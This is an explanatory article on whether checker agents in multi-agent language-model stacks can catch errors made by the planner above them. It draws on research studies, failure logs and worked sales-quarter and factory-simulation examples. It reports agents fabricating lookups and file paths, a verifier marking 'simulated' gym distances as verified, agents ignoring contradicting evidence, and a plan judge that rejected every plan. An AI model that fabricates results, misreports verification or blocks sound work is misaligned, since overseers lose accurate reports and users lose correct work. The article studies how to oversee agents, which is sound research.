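# Can a checker in a stack of AI agents catch the errors of the planner above it?

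## What is a nested agent stack, and where do its checkers get their criteria?

A nested agent stack is a software system in which language-model agents give tasks to other agents, in two or more levels. The top agent splits a person's request into parts, the agents below it carry out those parts, and a component usually checks the results before the person gets them.

A large language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a repeating loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools (a web search, a database query, a command on a computer), and observes the outcome. They call the software that runs this loop the harness. A program that sends one question to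 a model and prints the answer isn't an agent, because it has no loop.

The planner is the agent at the top of a stack, also called the orchestrator, manager or lead agent. It interprets the request, divides it into tasks and decides what counts as done. A worker is an agent that carries out a task set by the planner. A checker is any component that judges a plan or a result, and it can be another language model or a few lines of ordinary code. The brief is the text the planner gives a worker or checker, containing the task and the criteria. The principal is the person or organisation whose request the stack serves.

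Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that takes the user's question, works out a strategy and starts three to five subagents that search in parallel. The brief for each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. Early briefs were sometimes just an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent then researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The subagents could search well, but the lead agent had described the question too vaguely. Anthropic kept the design because a lead agent with subagents beat a single agent by 90.2% on its internal research test.

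Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connect agents to one another by design. The exception was coding tools, which already start workers for sub-tasks. Researchers are building deeper stacks. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts a planner above a set of local orchestrators, each of which sends out its own researchers and verifiers. On 200 hard web-research questions, the system launched about 23 workers per question.

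### One request on its way down

A later engineering post by Anthropic shows how a request passes through each level of a harness that builds whole applications. The one-sentence request was for a retro game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor, behaviours for the game's characters and objects, and a playable test mode. The planner expanded this into a specification of 16 features over ten rounds of work. It went well beyond the request, adding sound effects, an AI-assisted sprite generator and shareable links, partly because the engineer had told it to be ambitious.

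Before each round, the worker and the checker (Anthropic calls them the generator and the evaluator) agreed on a contract that defined "done" for the next feature. The third round's contract had 27 criteria for the level editor. The worker then built the feature, and the checker clicked through the running program and filed a bug wherever the behaviour didn't match the contract.

By that point the user's wishes existed in three versions: the original sentence, the planner's specification and the contract. Unlike many checkers, this one had a say in the contract, but the contract was based on the specification, and the post describes no step that compares the specification with the user's sentence. When the same kind of checker reviewed a music program in another project, it objected that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, noting that "the spec explicitly calls for" such features.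 The engineer kept the planner away from technical detail, out of concern that a mistake in the specification would spread into everything built from it. The engineer also supplied general criteria for functionality, visual design and code quality, so some of the standards didn't come from the planner.

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system in which the planner writes nearly all of the criteria. For each subtask, the planner writes instructions for the worker and tests that the result must pass. Some tests are short Python programs, about 14 per task on a set of difficult programming problems, and others are English sentences that a language model applies. The workers never see the overall task. The checker runs the tests, and the subtask fails if any test fails. After three failed attempts, the planner writes a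 new plan.

Xu and colleagues chose this deliberately so that the planner would reason about the whole task and the checker would only have to apply tests. The checker's prompt also has a slot for an "original task input", so it may see more than the tests, but its job is still to apply them. On olympiad mathematics problems, VeriMAP got 41.2% right, against 29.0% for a version whose checker simply judged each result against the subtask's instruction. Criteria written by the planner are therefore a good way to check workers' results. They are also inherited criteria, meaning standards that a checker receives from the planner rather than deriving itself, and Xu and colleagues concede that a weak planner may write poor tests.

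### The sales quarter, twice

Suppose that in mid-August a sales director asks her company's agent system for last quarter's sales. The company's fiscal year begins on 1 February, so she means May to July, but the last calendar quarter ran from April to June. Sales were 4.0 million dollars in April, 3.0 in May, 3.5 in June and 5.0 in July.

In one run, the planner assumes the calendar quarter and writes a brief to add up sales from 1 April to 30 June and accept the result if the dates match and the sum is right. The worker does this correctly and returns 10.5 million. The checker adds the months again, gets the same total, finds that the dates match the brief, and passes the result, although the figure the director wanted was 11.5 million.

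In another run, the planner has the fiscal calendar and the brief specifies 1 May to 31 July. The worker makes an addition error and returns 10.5 million. The checker adds the months again, gets 11.5 million and rejects the result. The worker tries again, and the director gets her figure.

| | Wrong quarter in the brief | Wrong sum by the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Period in the brief | April to June | May to July |
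| Worker's first result | 10.5 million | 10.5 million |
| Checker's own sum | 10.5 million | 11.5 million |
| Verdict | Pass | Reject |
| What the director receives | 10.5 million (wrong) | 11.5 million (right) |

The worker returned the same wrong figure both times. The bad sum is an execution error, which means the result fails to meet the brief. The wrong quarter is a planner error, which means the plan or brief itself is at fault, so work can meet the brief and still fail the request. A checker that compares results with the brief looks only for execution errors. It can catch all of them and the director can still take the wrong number into her meeting. Reid and colleagues list this among their risk factors as the "task verification gap", which exists whenever no agent compares the system's output with the user's overall task.

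Some systems already use the distinction when they repair errors. When an agent fails in *Meta-Agent* (2026), the system sorts the error by type. For some errors, it has the same agent try again with feedback. For a "structural" error, such as a flawed division of the task, it makes a new plan. This is sensible, but the sorting starts only after a failure is detected, and none is detected in the wrong-quarter run.

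More structured communication between agents would not expose the planner's error in the sales example either. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on a plain-text request without a departure city, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. They propose a form with named fields, where an empty airport field stops the booking until somebody fills it. Such a form catches missing entries, but the planner would have entered 1 April to 30 June, which is a well-formed date range.

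### Below, beside and above the planner

A checker's chance of catching the planner's errors depends a good deal on its position in the stack. The checker in the sales example is below the planner, as VeriMAP's is, meaning that it takes its task and criteria from the planner's brief.

A checker beside the planner works from the same request and judges the plan, but has no access to the user. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues tested this arrangement in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026). Before any worker starts, their verifier checks whether the plan is complete, whether the workers can execute it and whether the dependencies between steps are correct. If the verifier finds a concrete defect, the planner revises the plan, at most twice. Otherwise the verifier approves it. Jiang and colleagues chose approval as the default because language models asked to correct themselves tend to report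 faults that aren't there.

A checker above the planner has its own access to the principal and can overrule the plan. In the sales example, it could ask the director which quarter she meant. In practice, this checker is often a person. In *Mozi*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a drug-discovery system whose top agent makes the plan and also judges, through a self-correction prompt, whether the work so far is sufficient. That loop has no separate critic, but expert scientists can step in at checkpoints placed where decisions are most uncertain. Their review matters because choosing a protein form unrelated to the disease invalidates every later computation, however well it runs.

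Real designs don't always fit one position. In the system of Deng and colleagues, a local orchestrator sends out the verifier, so the verifier sits low in the chain of command. Yet it receives the original task along with the proposed answer and supporting reports, and has to list every requirement as answered or missing. It therefore has an independent route, meaning a way to learn what the user asked or what is true without going through the planner. Given the director's question, such a verifier would read the words "last quarter's sales" for itself and might notice that they have two readings. It still wouldn't know which one she meant, because the fiscal calendar isn't in the question or the brief. Somebody has to look it up or ask her.

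### Three ways to miss a planner error

If a checker receives its brief from the planner, can it find out that the brief departs from the request, and can it get the brief changed? It may lack the information to see the error, the ability to recognise it, or the authority to act on it.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, make a closely related distinction between authority and capacity for people who approve code written by agents. Authority is the formal right to make a decision. Capacity is being able to reconstruct, in the time available, why the decision is justified and how it could go wrong, and it depends on time, attention and access to the primary material. They argue from definitions and offer no measurements, but the distinction is useful here. Access to the material also needs to be separated from the skill to use it, because a checker can have either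 without the other. Their human reviewers keep the authority but lose the capacity, whereas a checker in an agent stack can easily have the capacity but lack the authority.

Missing information is the clearest case. The checker in the wrong-quarter run has a date range and a sum. It has no information about the fiscal year, so a more capable checker would pass the result just as readily.

Suppose instead that the checker has the director's question and the company's accounting handbook, but fails to connect them. That is a failure of ability, and an experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows something like it. Their verifier judged whether plans were complete, which requires the task as well as the plan, so it had both. On a benchmark of tool-use tasks, teams with GLM-5.1 as planner succeeded 69.9% of the time, and 83.8% when GPT-5.4 checked the plans. When GPT-5.4 was the planner, adding GLM-5.1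 as checker lowered success from 80.4% to 75.3%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a checker is worth adding only if it could have made a better plan than the planner. "Only" is a little too strong, because GLM-5.1 gained 4.6 points by checking its own plans, and the comparison covers just a handful of teams.

A checker also needs to be able to judge how serious a fault is. In Anthropic's application-building work, early versions of the checker found real problems but concluded that they were minor and approved the work.

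Authority is the easiest of the three to overlook. Suppose the sales checker does know about the fiscal calendar but can only pass or fail the sum. If it passes the sum, the wrong quarter goes through. If it fails the sum and the stack works like VeriMAP, its explanation goes first to the worker, who has never seen the director's question and whose arithmetic was right. The planner learns of the problem only after three failed attempts, and then decides how to interpret it. Whether a checker may bypass the planner and report to the director depends partly on whom a subordinate agent is supposed to obey.

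Each of these failures needs a different fix. Using a stronger model won't help a checker that sees only the dates 1 April to 30 June. Giving a checker the accounting handbook won't help if it has no way to reject the dates.

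## Can a checker detect a fault in the criteria it was given?

A checker can detect a fault in its criteria if the fault makes the criteria look odd, or if the checker has a source of information besides the planner. Otherwise it can't detect the fault, however capable it is.

Call the request R. It includes whatever the principal means but leaves unsaid, such as which quarter the sales director has in mind. K stands for the planner's criteria, O for the worker's output, and V for the checker's verdict, which is either "pass" or "reject". If everything that reaches the checker comes through the planner, the influence runs in one direction:

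R → K → O → V

The checker also reads K directly, but that adds no new source, because the planner wrote K.

Now put a second company beside the sales director's, with identical monthly sales but a fiscal year that follows the calendar. Its director asks the same question on the same day, and both planners write the brief from the wrong-quarter run, for sales from 1 April to 30 June. That brief is right for one company and wrong for the other, but the two checkers receive exactly the same text and the same sum. A language model can answer the same input differently on different runs, so the verdict may vary. The chance of a rejection is still the same at both companies:

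P(reject | K, and K is right) = P(reject | K, and K is wrong)

A stronger model, or a prompt that tells the checker to be suspicious, may change that chance, but it does so at both companies at once. If the checker catches more errors at one company, it also raises more false alarms at the other by rejecting work or a plan that was correct.

The equation holds for one brief at a time, but across many requests, wrong briefs may differ from right ones on average. A planner that has misunderstood a request might write an impossible date or ask for a figure that the company doesn't keep, which it would seldom do if it had understood the request. A checker that rejects odd-looking briefs therefore rejects more wrong ones than right ones, but it misses the wrong briefs that look ordinary.

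The checker's rejection rate on wrong briefs can exceed its rejection rate on right ones by at most the total variation distance between the two groups of briefs. This distance is 0 if both groups contain the same texts in the same proportions and 1 if they have no text in common.

### The data-processing inequality

The data-processing inequality is a general theorem in information theory about chains of this kind. In an engineering example from a Cambridge handout by Venkataramanan (2015), *Data Processing, Fano’s Inequality, Channel Coding Converse*, X is a signal, Y is a noisy copy of it, and Z is an estimate of X computed from Y alone. The inequality states that Z can't contain more information about X than Y does. Xie puts it more bluntly in lecture slides: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

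In an agent stack, the planner turns the request R into a brief K, which may lose or distort details, and the checker computes its verdict V from the brief alone. The verdict therefore can't contain more information about the request than the brief does. Formally, I(R; V) ≤ I(R; K), where I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the planner drops a detail of the request and nothing else in the brief hints at it, the checker can't recover that detail by thinking harder about the brief.

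*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the theorem to language-model agents. It compares an agent that has the full context with agents that receive only messages computed from that context. A message such as a brief can't carry more information about the correct answer than the context it was computed from, so an agent with the full context can do at least as well as one with only the message.

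The proof assumes an agent that makes the best possible use of the information it has. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* makes the same qualification for image and signal classifiers. An ideal classifier gains nothing from having its input cleaned up first, but engineers commonly do this for real classifiers. Real checkers aren't ideal either. A checker that reads a brief clause by clause may notice a contradiction that it would miss in a quick reading. This brings the checker closer to the limit that the brief sets, but doesn't raise the limit.

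### An invented example with numbers

In an invented example, a planner misreads 10% of requests and writes a wrong brief for each. A checker that sees only the briefs rejects 30% of the wrong ones because they look odd, and 5% of the right ones for the same reason. A checker that can also read the requests independently of the planner rejects 80% of the wrong briefs and the same 5% of the right ones.

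| Out of 1,000 requests | Checker with the brief only | Checker with an independent route |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong briefs rejected | 30 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Right briefs rejected | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Wrong briefs accepted | 70 | 20 |
| Right briefs accepted | 855 | 855 |
| Share of accepted briefs that are wrong | 7.6% | 2.3% |

The checker that sees only the brief lowers the share of wrong briefs from 10% to 7.6% among those it accepts. But 45 of its 75 rejections are false alarms, and the principal still gets a wrong result 70 times.

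*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the formula behind such tables. Passing a check multiplies the odds that a result is right by the ratio of the acceptance rate for right results to the acceptance rate for wrong ones. The odds in the example start at 9 to 1. The checker with only the brief has a ratio of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, which raises the odds to about 12 to 1. The independent route has a ratio of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, which raises them to about 43 to 1. A checker that rejected 5% of right briefs and 5% of wrong ones would have a ratio of 1 and leave the odds at 9 to 1.

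Adding more checkers may not help, because three checkers reading the same brief are unlikely to make their errors independently, as Aksu's proof requires. If their errors were independent and each checker had the first ratio, only 4.3% of accepted briefs would be wrong by the formula. But if 70 wrong briefs look perfectly normal, they look normal to all three checkers, and the share stays at 7.6%.

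### What gets round the planner

The 30% was an assumption, and much depends on it. A wrong brief can look odd to a checker that has nothing else to read if the brief contradicts itself or conflicts with the checker's general knowledge.

A brief might ask for the second fiscal quarter, mention that the fiscal year begins in February, and then give the dates as April to June. A careful checker can see that these details conflict. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a systematic way to look for such conflicts. The method extracts rules from a long specification, arranges them in a graph, and has a language model examine groups of related rules. The test document is OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The method doesn't require knowing what the writers intended, so it works on a brief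 whose author is unavailable, but it can't find a mistake that runs consistently through the whole document.

General knowledge helps a checker notice a brief that asks for sales on 31 June. The checker may also know that many companies don't use the calendar year, but this casts doubt on both companies' briefs equally. But if the brief names a listed company whose fiscal year the model learned in training, the checker has information about the request that didn't come from the planner, and the chain no longer holds.

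Evidence from the environment also breaks the chain. Suppose the worker queries the sales database and gets back a table whose "fiscal quarter" column gives May, June and July the same number. The output now contains a fact about the company that the planner never supplied. *PACE* (2026) similarly notes that the bound for language-model agents can fail when they use outside tools or run code in separate environments. The bound can also fail when a single agent loses track of a long context. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found evidence against the error in 72% of failed runs, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

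The most direct way for a checker to catch a fault in its criteria is to read the original request. If the director asked for sales net of returns and the planner's brief doesn't mention returns, the brief looks normal on its own, but anyone who reads it next to her message can see what is missing.

The argument therefore limits what a checker can detect but does not rule out detection. A checker that sees only the brief will catch those of the planner's misreadings that leave a trace in it, so its usefulness depends largely on how many do.

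### Thirty silent errors in factory models

*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) describes a comparable case, although it had no planner and no checking agent. One agent read a written description of a factory and built a simulation of it. Automatic checks then examined the simulation without access to the description. The agent's reading of the description corresponds to K, because any misreading goes into the simulation that the checks examine.

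A discrete-event simulation is a program that moves from one event to the next (a part arrives, a machine finishes) and estimates figures such as parts per hour. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira set 18 simulation tasks, ranging from a single machine to published production lines. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, made 243 attempts in total under several versions of the tools. The researchers judged each finished simulation by running it 100 times and comparing the results with those of a reference model they had written. Throughput and utilisation had to agree within 5%, and queue contents and waiting times within 15%.

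Of the 243 attempts, 207 produced a valid model and six hit a limit on tokens (the units of text a language model processes). The other 30 produced a model that built and ran but gave wrong answers. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira call these silent errors.

The simulator had a gate that built each model, ran it briefly and rejected it if it crashed, stalled or locked up. The gate rejected nothing in the 216 attempts that used it. The researchers then tried it on 45 seeded faults, which are errors inserted on purpose to test whether a check finds them. It rejected four, each a missing connection that halted a closed production line. The gate can miss wrong routes, units or capacities because a factory model with those errors still builds and runs.

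The researchers next wrote eight checks on how a model behaves. One tests whether parts reach the exit. Another tests Little's law, under which the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time they spend there. A third looks for operators who are busy while their station is stopped. Together, the checks flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors and raised false alarms on 21 of the 207 valid models.

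| Error | Attempts | Flagged | Conflict inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator counted as busy during a break | 15 | 15 | A busy operator at a stopped station |
| Demand doubled a second time | 9 | 0 | None |
| Wrong time unit | 3 | 1, by accident | None |
| Added a priority rule | 2 | 0 | None |
| Forklift handled parts differently from the description | 1 | 0 | None |

In the operator error, the agent stopped two stations for the break but not the operator. The simulation therefore counted the break as work and gave a utilisation of 94% instead of 88%. A check can find this error without the description, because in any factory, an operator at a stopped station should not count as working.

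The other 15 errors were misreadings. In one task, the agent read that demand "has doubled". The starting model already included the increase, but all nine attempts doubled it again, producing a coherent model of a busier factory than the one in the task. Two of the time-unit errors came from reading minutes as hours, which made throughput 60 times too low. An experienced engineer might have found such a slow factory suspicious, but none of the eight checks tested for a plausible speed. The one flag in this group came from the Little's law check, which misfired because the test run was short and didn't detect the wrong unit.

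Before the checks, 30 of the 237 finished models (12.7%) were wrong. If an engineer threw out every flagged model, 14 of the remaining 200 (7%) would still be wrong, all of them misreadings. The checks caught the other 16 wrong models, but the researchers treat that result as an upper bound because they wrote the checks after seeing the failures. The same checks caught only 11 of the 45 seeded faults, while comparison with the reference model caught 32.

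Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira conclude that only a check against the specification can reveal the misreadings. But even that check might have missed the doubled demand. All nine agents had the description and the starting model and read them the same way, so a checker with the same two documents could easily have done so too. No agent asked a question in any attempt. The researchers suggest having the agent list the ambiguities in a request before it starts, which would take little effort, but they didn't test it.

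Clearer criteria did seem to prevent the operator error. When the same agent wrote six of the tasks directly in Python, its instructions defined each figure it had to report, including that an operator was "busy working on a part". All 18 of those attempts were valid. When the agent used the simulator, 15 of 18 were valid, and the other three all had the operator error. The agent was using a different tool in each case, so the instructions weren't the only difference.

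In another case from the study, an independent model exposed an expert's mistake. Agents rebuilt a published model of a welding workshop that makes foundations for offshore wind turbines. Three Python versions gave 5.11 to 5.14 working days per foundation, but the published model gave 4.84. The researchers traced the gap to the published model, where one operation used the wrong crane. Agents built nine more models from a corrected specification, and these came within 0.4% of the corrected expert model.

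Before the correction, the simulator models closest to the expert's published figure were ones whose agents had reported simplifying some of the rules, so matching that figure was a poor sign of accuracy. The routes also weren't fully independent, since the person who prepared the specification had helped write the original model.

### A faulty plan that passed every step check

The factory study checked finished models. A small pilot in *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) shows a fault in a plan getting past checks on each step. The proposed system has separate checks for single steps, for how the steps fit together and for the final answer. Some checks are gates, which are ordinary code that tests one condition, and others are judges, which are language models that answer one question. The pilot left out the check on how the steps fit together. It had 47 runs on five questions, and Afoud and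 Wu could score the results of 37. One small model with 8 billion parameters filled every role. The pilot doesn't support statistical conclusions, and Afoud and Wu draw none.

One question asked for the son of the Italian navigator who, working for England, explored the eastern coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The planner's first step was to find Esparza's birthplace, and the worker correctly returned Guadalajara, Mexico. The second step was already confused. It asked for the navigator father of a person "associated with the region", and the worker returned a wrong name. The planner had written the third step to find who explored the east coast of that result, as though the person were a region, and the worker returned James Cook. The worker found nothing on the last step before the budget ran out.

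Every completed step had an answer of the right type that appeared in a retrieved paragraph, so the gates passed each one. The check on the final answer never ran because there was no final answer. Afoud and Wu point out that code could have caught this fault by comparing types, since one step produced a person and the next needed a region. A checker could find this contradiction without the user's question because it is within the plan. Their proposed design leaves to a judge the harder case where the types agree but the plan has the wrong person or place.

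Afoud and Wu also consider a judge that may answer only questions for which the gates supply the evidence, such as whether a given passage supports an answer. This would stop the judge from objecting without grounds. They concede that such a judge "cannot detect a failure the deterministic layer [the gates] did not already suspect". They haven't tested this design, so the claim rests on argument. It follows from the same reasoning as before, with the gates in the planner's place, because the gates decide what the judge may consider.

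The pilot's actual plan judge had more freedom, but it rejected all five plans it saw. It usually did so because the plan didn't guarantee that one thing was the same as another, but no plan can guarantee what a search will return. Because the judge rejected everything, its verdicts couldn't separate faulty plans from sound ones. After the rejections, the system dropped the plan, treated the question as a single task and got four of five right. The version that kept its plans and had no judge got one of ten. From the success rate alone, the judge would have seemed able to recognise a bad plan.

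### Verification and validation

Software engineers call the two kinds of check validation and verification. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes Barry Boehm, who in 1984 summed up validation as "am I building the right product?" and verification as "am I building the product right?" Course notes from BYU describe verification as comparing each phase's product with that of the phase before, and add that this works "even if you're building the wrong product".

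A checker with inherited criteria does verification. In the wrong-quarter run it did this correctly, but nobody did the validation. The BYU notes list ways to validate a product, such as prototypes, usability tests and frequent versions that users can try. All of these show something to the product's users, whereas the sales checker had only the planner's text.

The older theory of program verification did not have to address faulty criteria, because it assumed that a person had written a correct specification. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that this assumption no longer holds with language models, since a model may now write both the work and the conditions that the work must meet. Yin therefore grades checking methods by where their conditions come from, and gives the lowest grade to conditions that the model under test declares for itself. In one case, a checker that had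 passed all 42 of its own tests received the wrong subproblems from the model it was checking, so it made sound judgments about the wrong problems. Yin presents the grading as a conceptual proposal, and the case studies behind it are modest.

Even a formal proof checker, which is about as strict as a checker can be, can miss a fault in the criteria it was given. Yin discusses a system called Safe, which uses the proof assistant Lean 4 to check mathematical reasoning step by step. A language model writes the formal statements that Lean checks, so if the model mistranslates a step, Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

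## How often do failures begin with the planner, and does anything below catch them?

In a study of 95 failed runs, the planner clearly caused about a tenth of the failures and may have caused more than half. Checkers below it rarely stopped its errors. But the study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often a checker catches a planner's error and prevents a failure.

The study is *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which also supplied the earlier figures on evidence that agents didn't use. For each run, it records where the error entered, how it spread, what contradicted it and what anyone did about it.

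### How the study traced each failure

Of the 95 runs, 88 come from Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It holds 184 failed attempts at questions from two benchmarks for AI assistants. Fifty-eight used Magentic-One, whose orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. The other 126 used CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of experts for each question. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive mistake in every run.

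The remaining seven runs come from a collection that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*

The researchers wrote a protocol of about four pages with 38 fields to fill in and gave it to Claude, Anthropic's language model. A separate instance read each transcript in full. Its main job was to find the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. It had to cite the step or line for each event so that a reader could check the entry.

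The annotation did not use the human labels, so the researchers could use them for comparison. Claude placed the start of the failure at the human annotators' decisive step in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs and earlier in 37. An earlier placement can be consistent with the human label, because the decisive step is the one whose correction would have avoided the failure, and the error may have entered before it. Usually the plan or the sheet of assumed facts already contained the wrong assumption, and an agent merely acted on it at the decisive step. In the median Who&When run, the fault entered 18% of the way through.

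No person has checked a sample of Claude's entries. The researchers say they wouldn't be surprised if such a check changed some of the labels for the kind of fault, which were the hardest part of the protocol.

### Ten wrong tasks and 56 faulty plans

The clearest planner errors are in the CaptainAgent runs. In ten of the 59 runs, the manager gave its group of experts a garbled task or a different one, so they never received the real question.

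Most of the study's other categories don't separate planners from workers. They record the phase of work in which the fault arose, and both planners and workers make decisions, take actions and read results.

| How the fault entered | Runs | Planner error? |
|---|---|---|
| A manager passed on a garbled or substituted task | 10 | Yes |
| Something else went wrong at the task-setting stage | 3 | Unclear |
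| An agent chose a plan, an action or a delegation | 24 | Some |
| An agent carried out a step | 34 | Probably few |
| An agent interpreted a result | 10 | Probably few |
| An agent checked the work, tried to recover or finished | 14 | Probably few |

The 24 runs in the third row mix a planner's choice of plan with a worker's choice of what to do next. Sorting by kind of fault doesn't show how many failures began with the planner either. In the largest group, 40 runs, an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. Another 25 runs began with a fabrication, such as a lookup that the agent never performed or a made-up file path that it passed to a tool.

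A different question in the protocol gives a much higher figure. Claude judged whether restoring the agent's state to just before the fault and letting it continue would have been enough, and found that it would in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

If the planner wrote all of those plans, briefs and rules, it would account for 59% of the failures. That is probably too high, because a worker can make its own plan and a stop rule may come from the software around the agents. Counting only the ten wrong tasks gives 11%, which is probably too low, because some of the 24 faulty choices must have been the planner's. The share also depends on the mix of systems, since faults entered at the task-setting stage in 20% of the CaptainAgent runs and in none of the 29 Magentic-One runs.

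### Noticing an error and removing it

In 68 runs, evidence contradicting the error was present before the failure, and in 32 of those it was already there when the error was introduced. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of the 68 runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

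Missing information can't explain those 60 runs, since an agent had the contradicting fact available. However, the figures cover every kind of error, and the study doesn't separate planner errors from worker errors. A checker may well do better or worse on planner errors alone.

Of the 29 runs in which a problem was flagged, the agent that had made the error or its orchestrator flagged it in 17, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in three. In 14 more runs, an agent only expressed doubt, with a remark such as "please verify", and nobody followed up.

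The system responded in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, and four removed part of it. In Magentic-One, for example, the orchestrator keeps a progress ledger, which often showed when the agents were looping. The orchestrator then made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief that caused the loop, and the loop came back in a different form.

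To remove such an error, the system has to find the false belief and withdraw it wherever agents have reused it, which could be in several places by the time of the failure. The typical error passed through five recorded steps on its way to the final answer, often from one agent's notes into a message and then into another agent's action.

The figure of zero successful removals understates how often the agents fixed errors, because the protocol recorded a fault only if its consequences reached the final failure, and those of a fully removed fault could hardly do so. In 11 runs, Claude placed the start of the failure later than the human annotators had, mostly because the agents had fixed the mistake the annotators marked and a different one then caused the failure.

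A collection of failures leaves out successful runs. Suppose planners make one error in each of 100 runs, and checkers catch 60 of them in time. Those 60 runs give the right answer, so the collection contains only the other 40, and anyone who studies it will find no errors that checkers caught in time.

### What 44 checkers would have had to look at

The researchers also labelled each run with failure modes from the taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues. They labelled 44 runs "incorrect verification", which means that somebody checked the work and approved something wrong. They traced these approvals to five kinds of origin. The last column of the table applies the study's definitions and examples to each origin.

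| Origin of the error | Runs | What the checker needed to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 16 | The facts behind the decision, such as the actual state of a file or website |
| Fabrication | 16 | The source of the claimed fact or result |
| Corrupted handoff | 6 | The user's own question, next to the task under review |
| Misread observation | 4 | The original page or tool output |
| Defective brief | 2 | The user's question, or the user if the question itself was faulty |

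To catch the 16 fabrications, a checker that had the user's question would still have needed to trace each claim to its source. Checking sources alone wouldn't have caught the six corrupted handoffs, because an answer could be well supported and still belong to the wrong task. The planner may have made some of the 16 wrong decisions, but the study doesn't report which agent made them.

Eight of the ten runs with a garbled or substituted task got the "incorrect verification" label. These are real examples of the wrong-quarter case, in which a checker approves an answer to a question the user didn't ask. The study records a fault's kind separately from when it entered, which is probably why the table has only six handoffs.

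But some of these tasks may have looked odd. In six of the ten runs, the group went ahead even though an agent seems to have had reason to query the task, since the researchers also labelled those runs "fail to ask for clarification".

In the study, Claude concluded from the transcripts that an independent judge who reads the unused evidence would have helped with 74% of the errors. It put the figure at 67% for a task contract, which fixes the goal and the criteria at the start. Nobody has rerun the agents with either control. A contract would have helped with the ten wrong tasks only if it came from the user's question and not from the manager.

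### What the older labels count

Cemri and colleagues worked with six expert annotators to develop MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes, from runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. The modes fall into three groups. In an early version of the data, specification issues made up 41.8% of failures, misalignment between agents 36.9%, and task verification 21.3%, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

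The group's name is misleading, and the 41.8% is not the planner's share of failures. The group's five modes are disobeying the task specification, disobeying a role specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history and not knowing when to stop. An agent that disobeys a correct brief has made an execution error, while a planner error can show up in the misalignment group, for example as a task that has drifted from its goal. Later versions call the first group "system design issues", which is broader but still doesn't identify the planner.

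A run's label may not identify what caused the failure. Of the 95 runs, the researchers labeled 49 "disobey task specification", and 38 of those began with a wrong decision or a fabrication. In six others, the manager had passed on a garbled or substituted task, so the experts were labeled as disobeying a task they had never received.

MAST has since grown to 1,642 transcripts, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labelled them. The larger collection gives more examples, but its labels, like the 95-run study's, still depend on a model's interpretation of the transcript.

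In Who&When, Zhang and colleagues name the agent that made the decisive mistake, but a worker can make that mistake while following a bad plan, so blaming a worker doesn't rule out a planning error. Some labels are also doubtful because, in 25 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter cut off the orchestrator and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The labels blame the orchestrator in four of these runs and another agent in 21. The 95-run study found these crashes with a text search of the logs, so this result doesn't depend on Claude's reading.

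Finding the decisive mistake is hard even with hindsight. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system to find it and tests the system on Who&When. The best versions found the decisive step in 46.0% of the CaptainAgent runs and 29.1% of the Magentic-One runs, better than the earlier methods in the comparison.

FALAT first uses the question, the agents' roles, their tools and the failed answer to work out how the task should have gone. It leaves out the agents' intermediate reasoning because a run can stay coherent after an early error, with each later step a sensible response to a false premise. A checker in a live run has a harder job, because FALAT starts with a run already known to have failed.

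### Faults inserted on purpose

An experiment with seeded faults can avoid some of these problems. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) seeds five faults into a chain of arithmetic steps, each of which needs the previous step's result. The fault closest to a bad brief is ambiguous delegation, which leaves the intended operation unclear.

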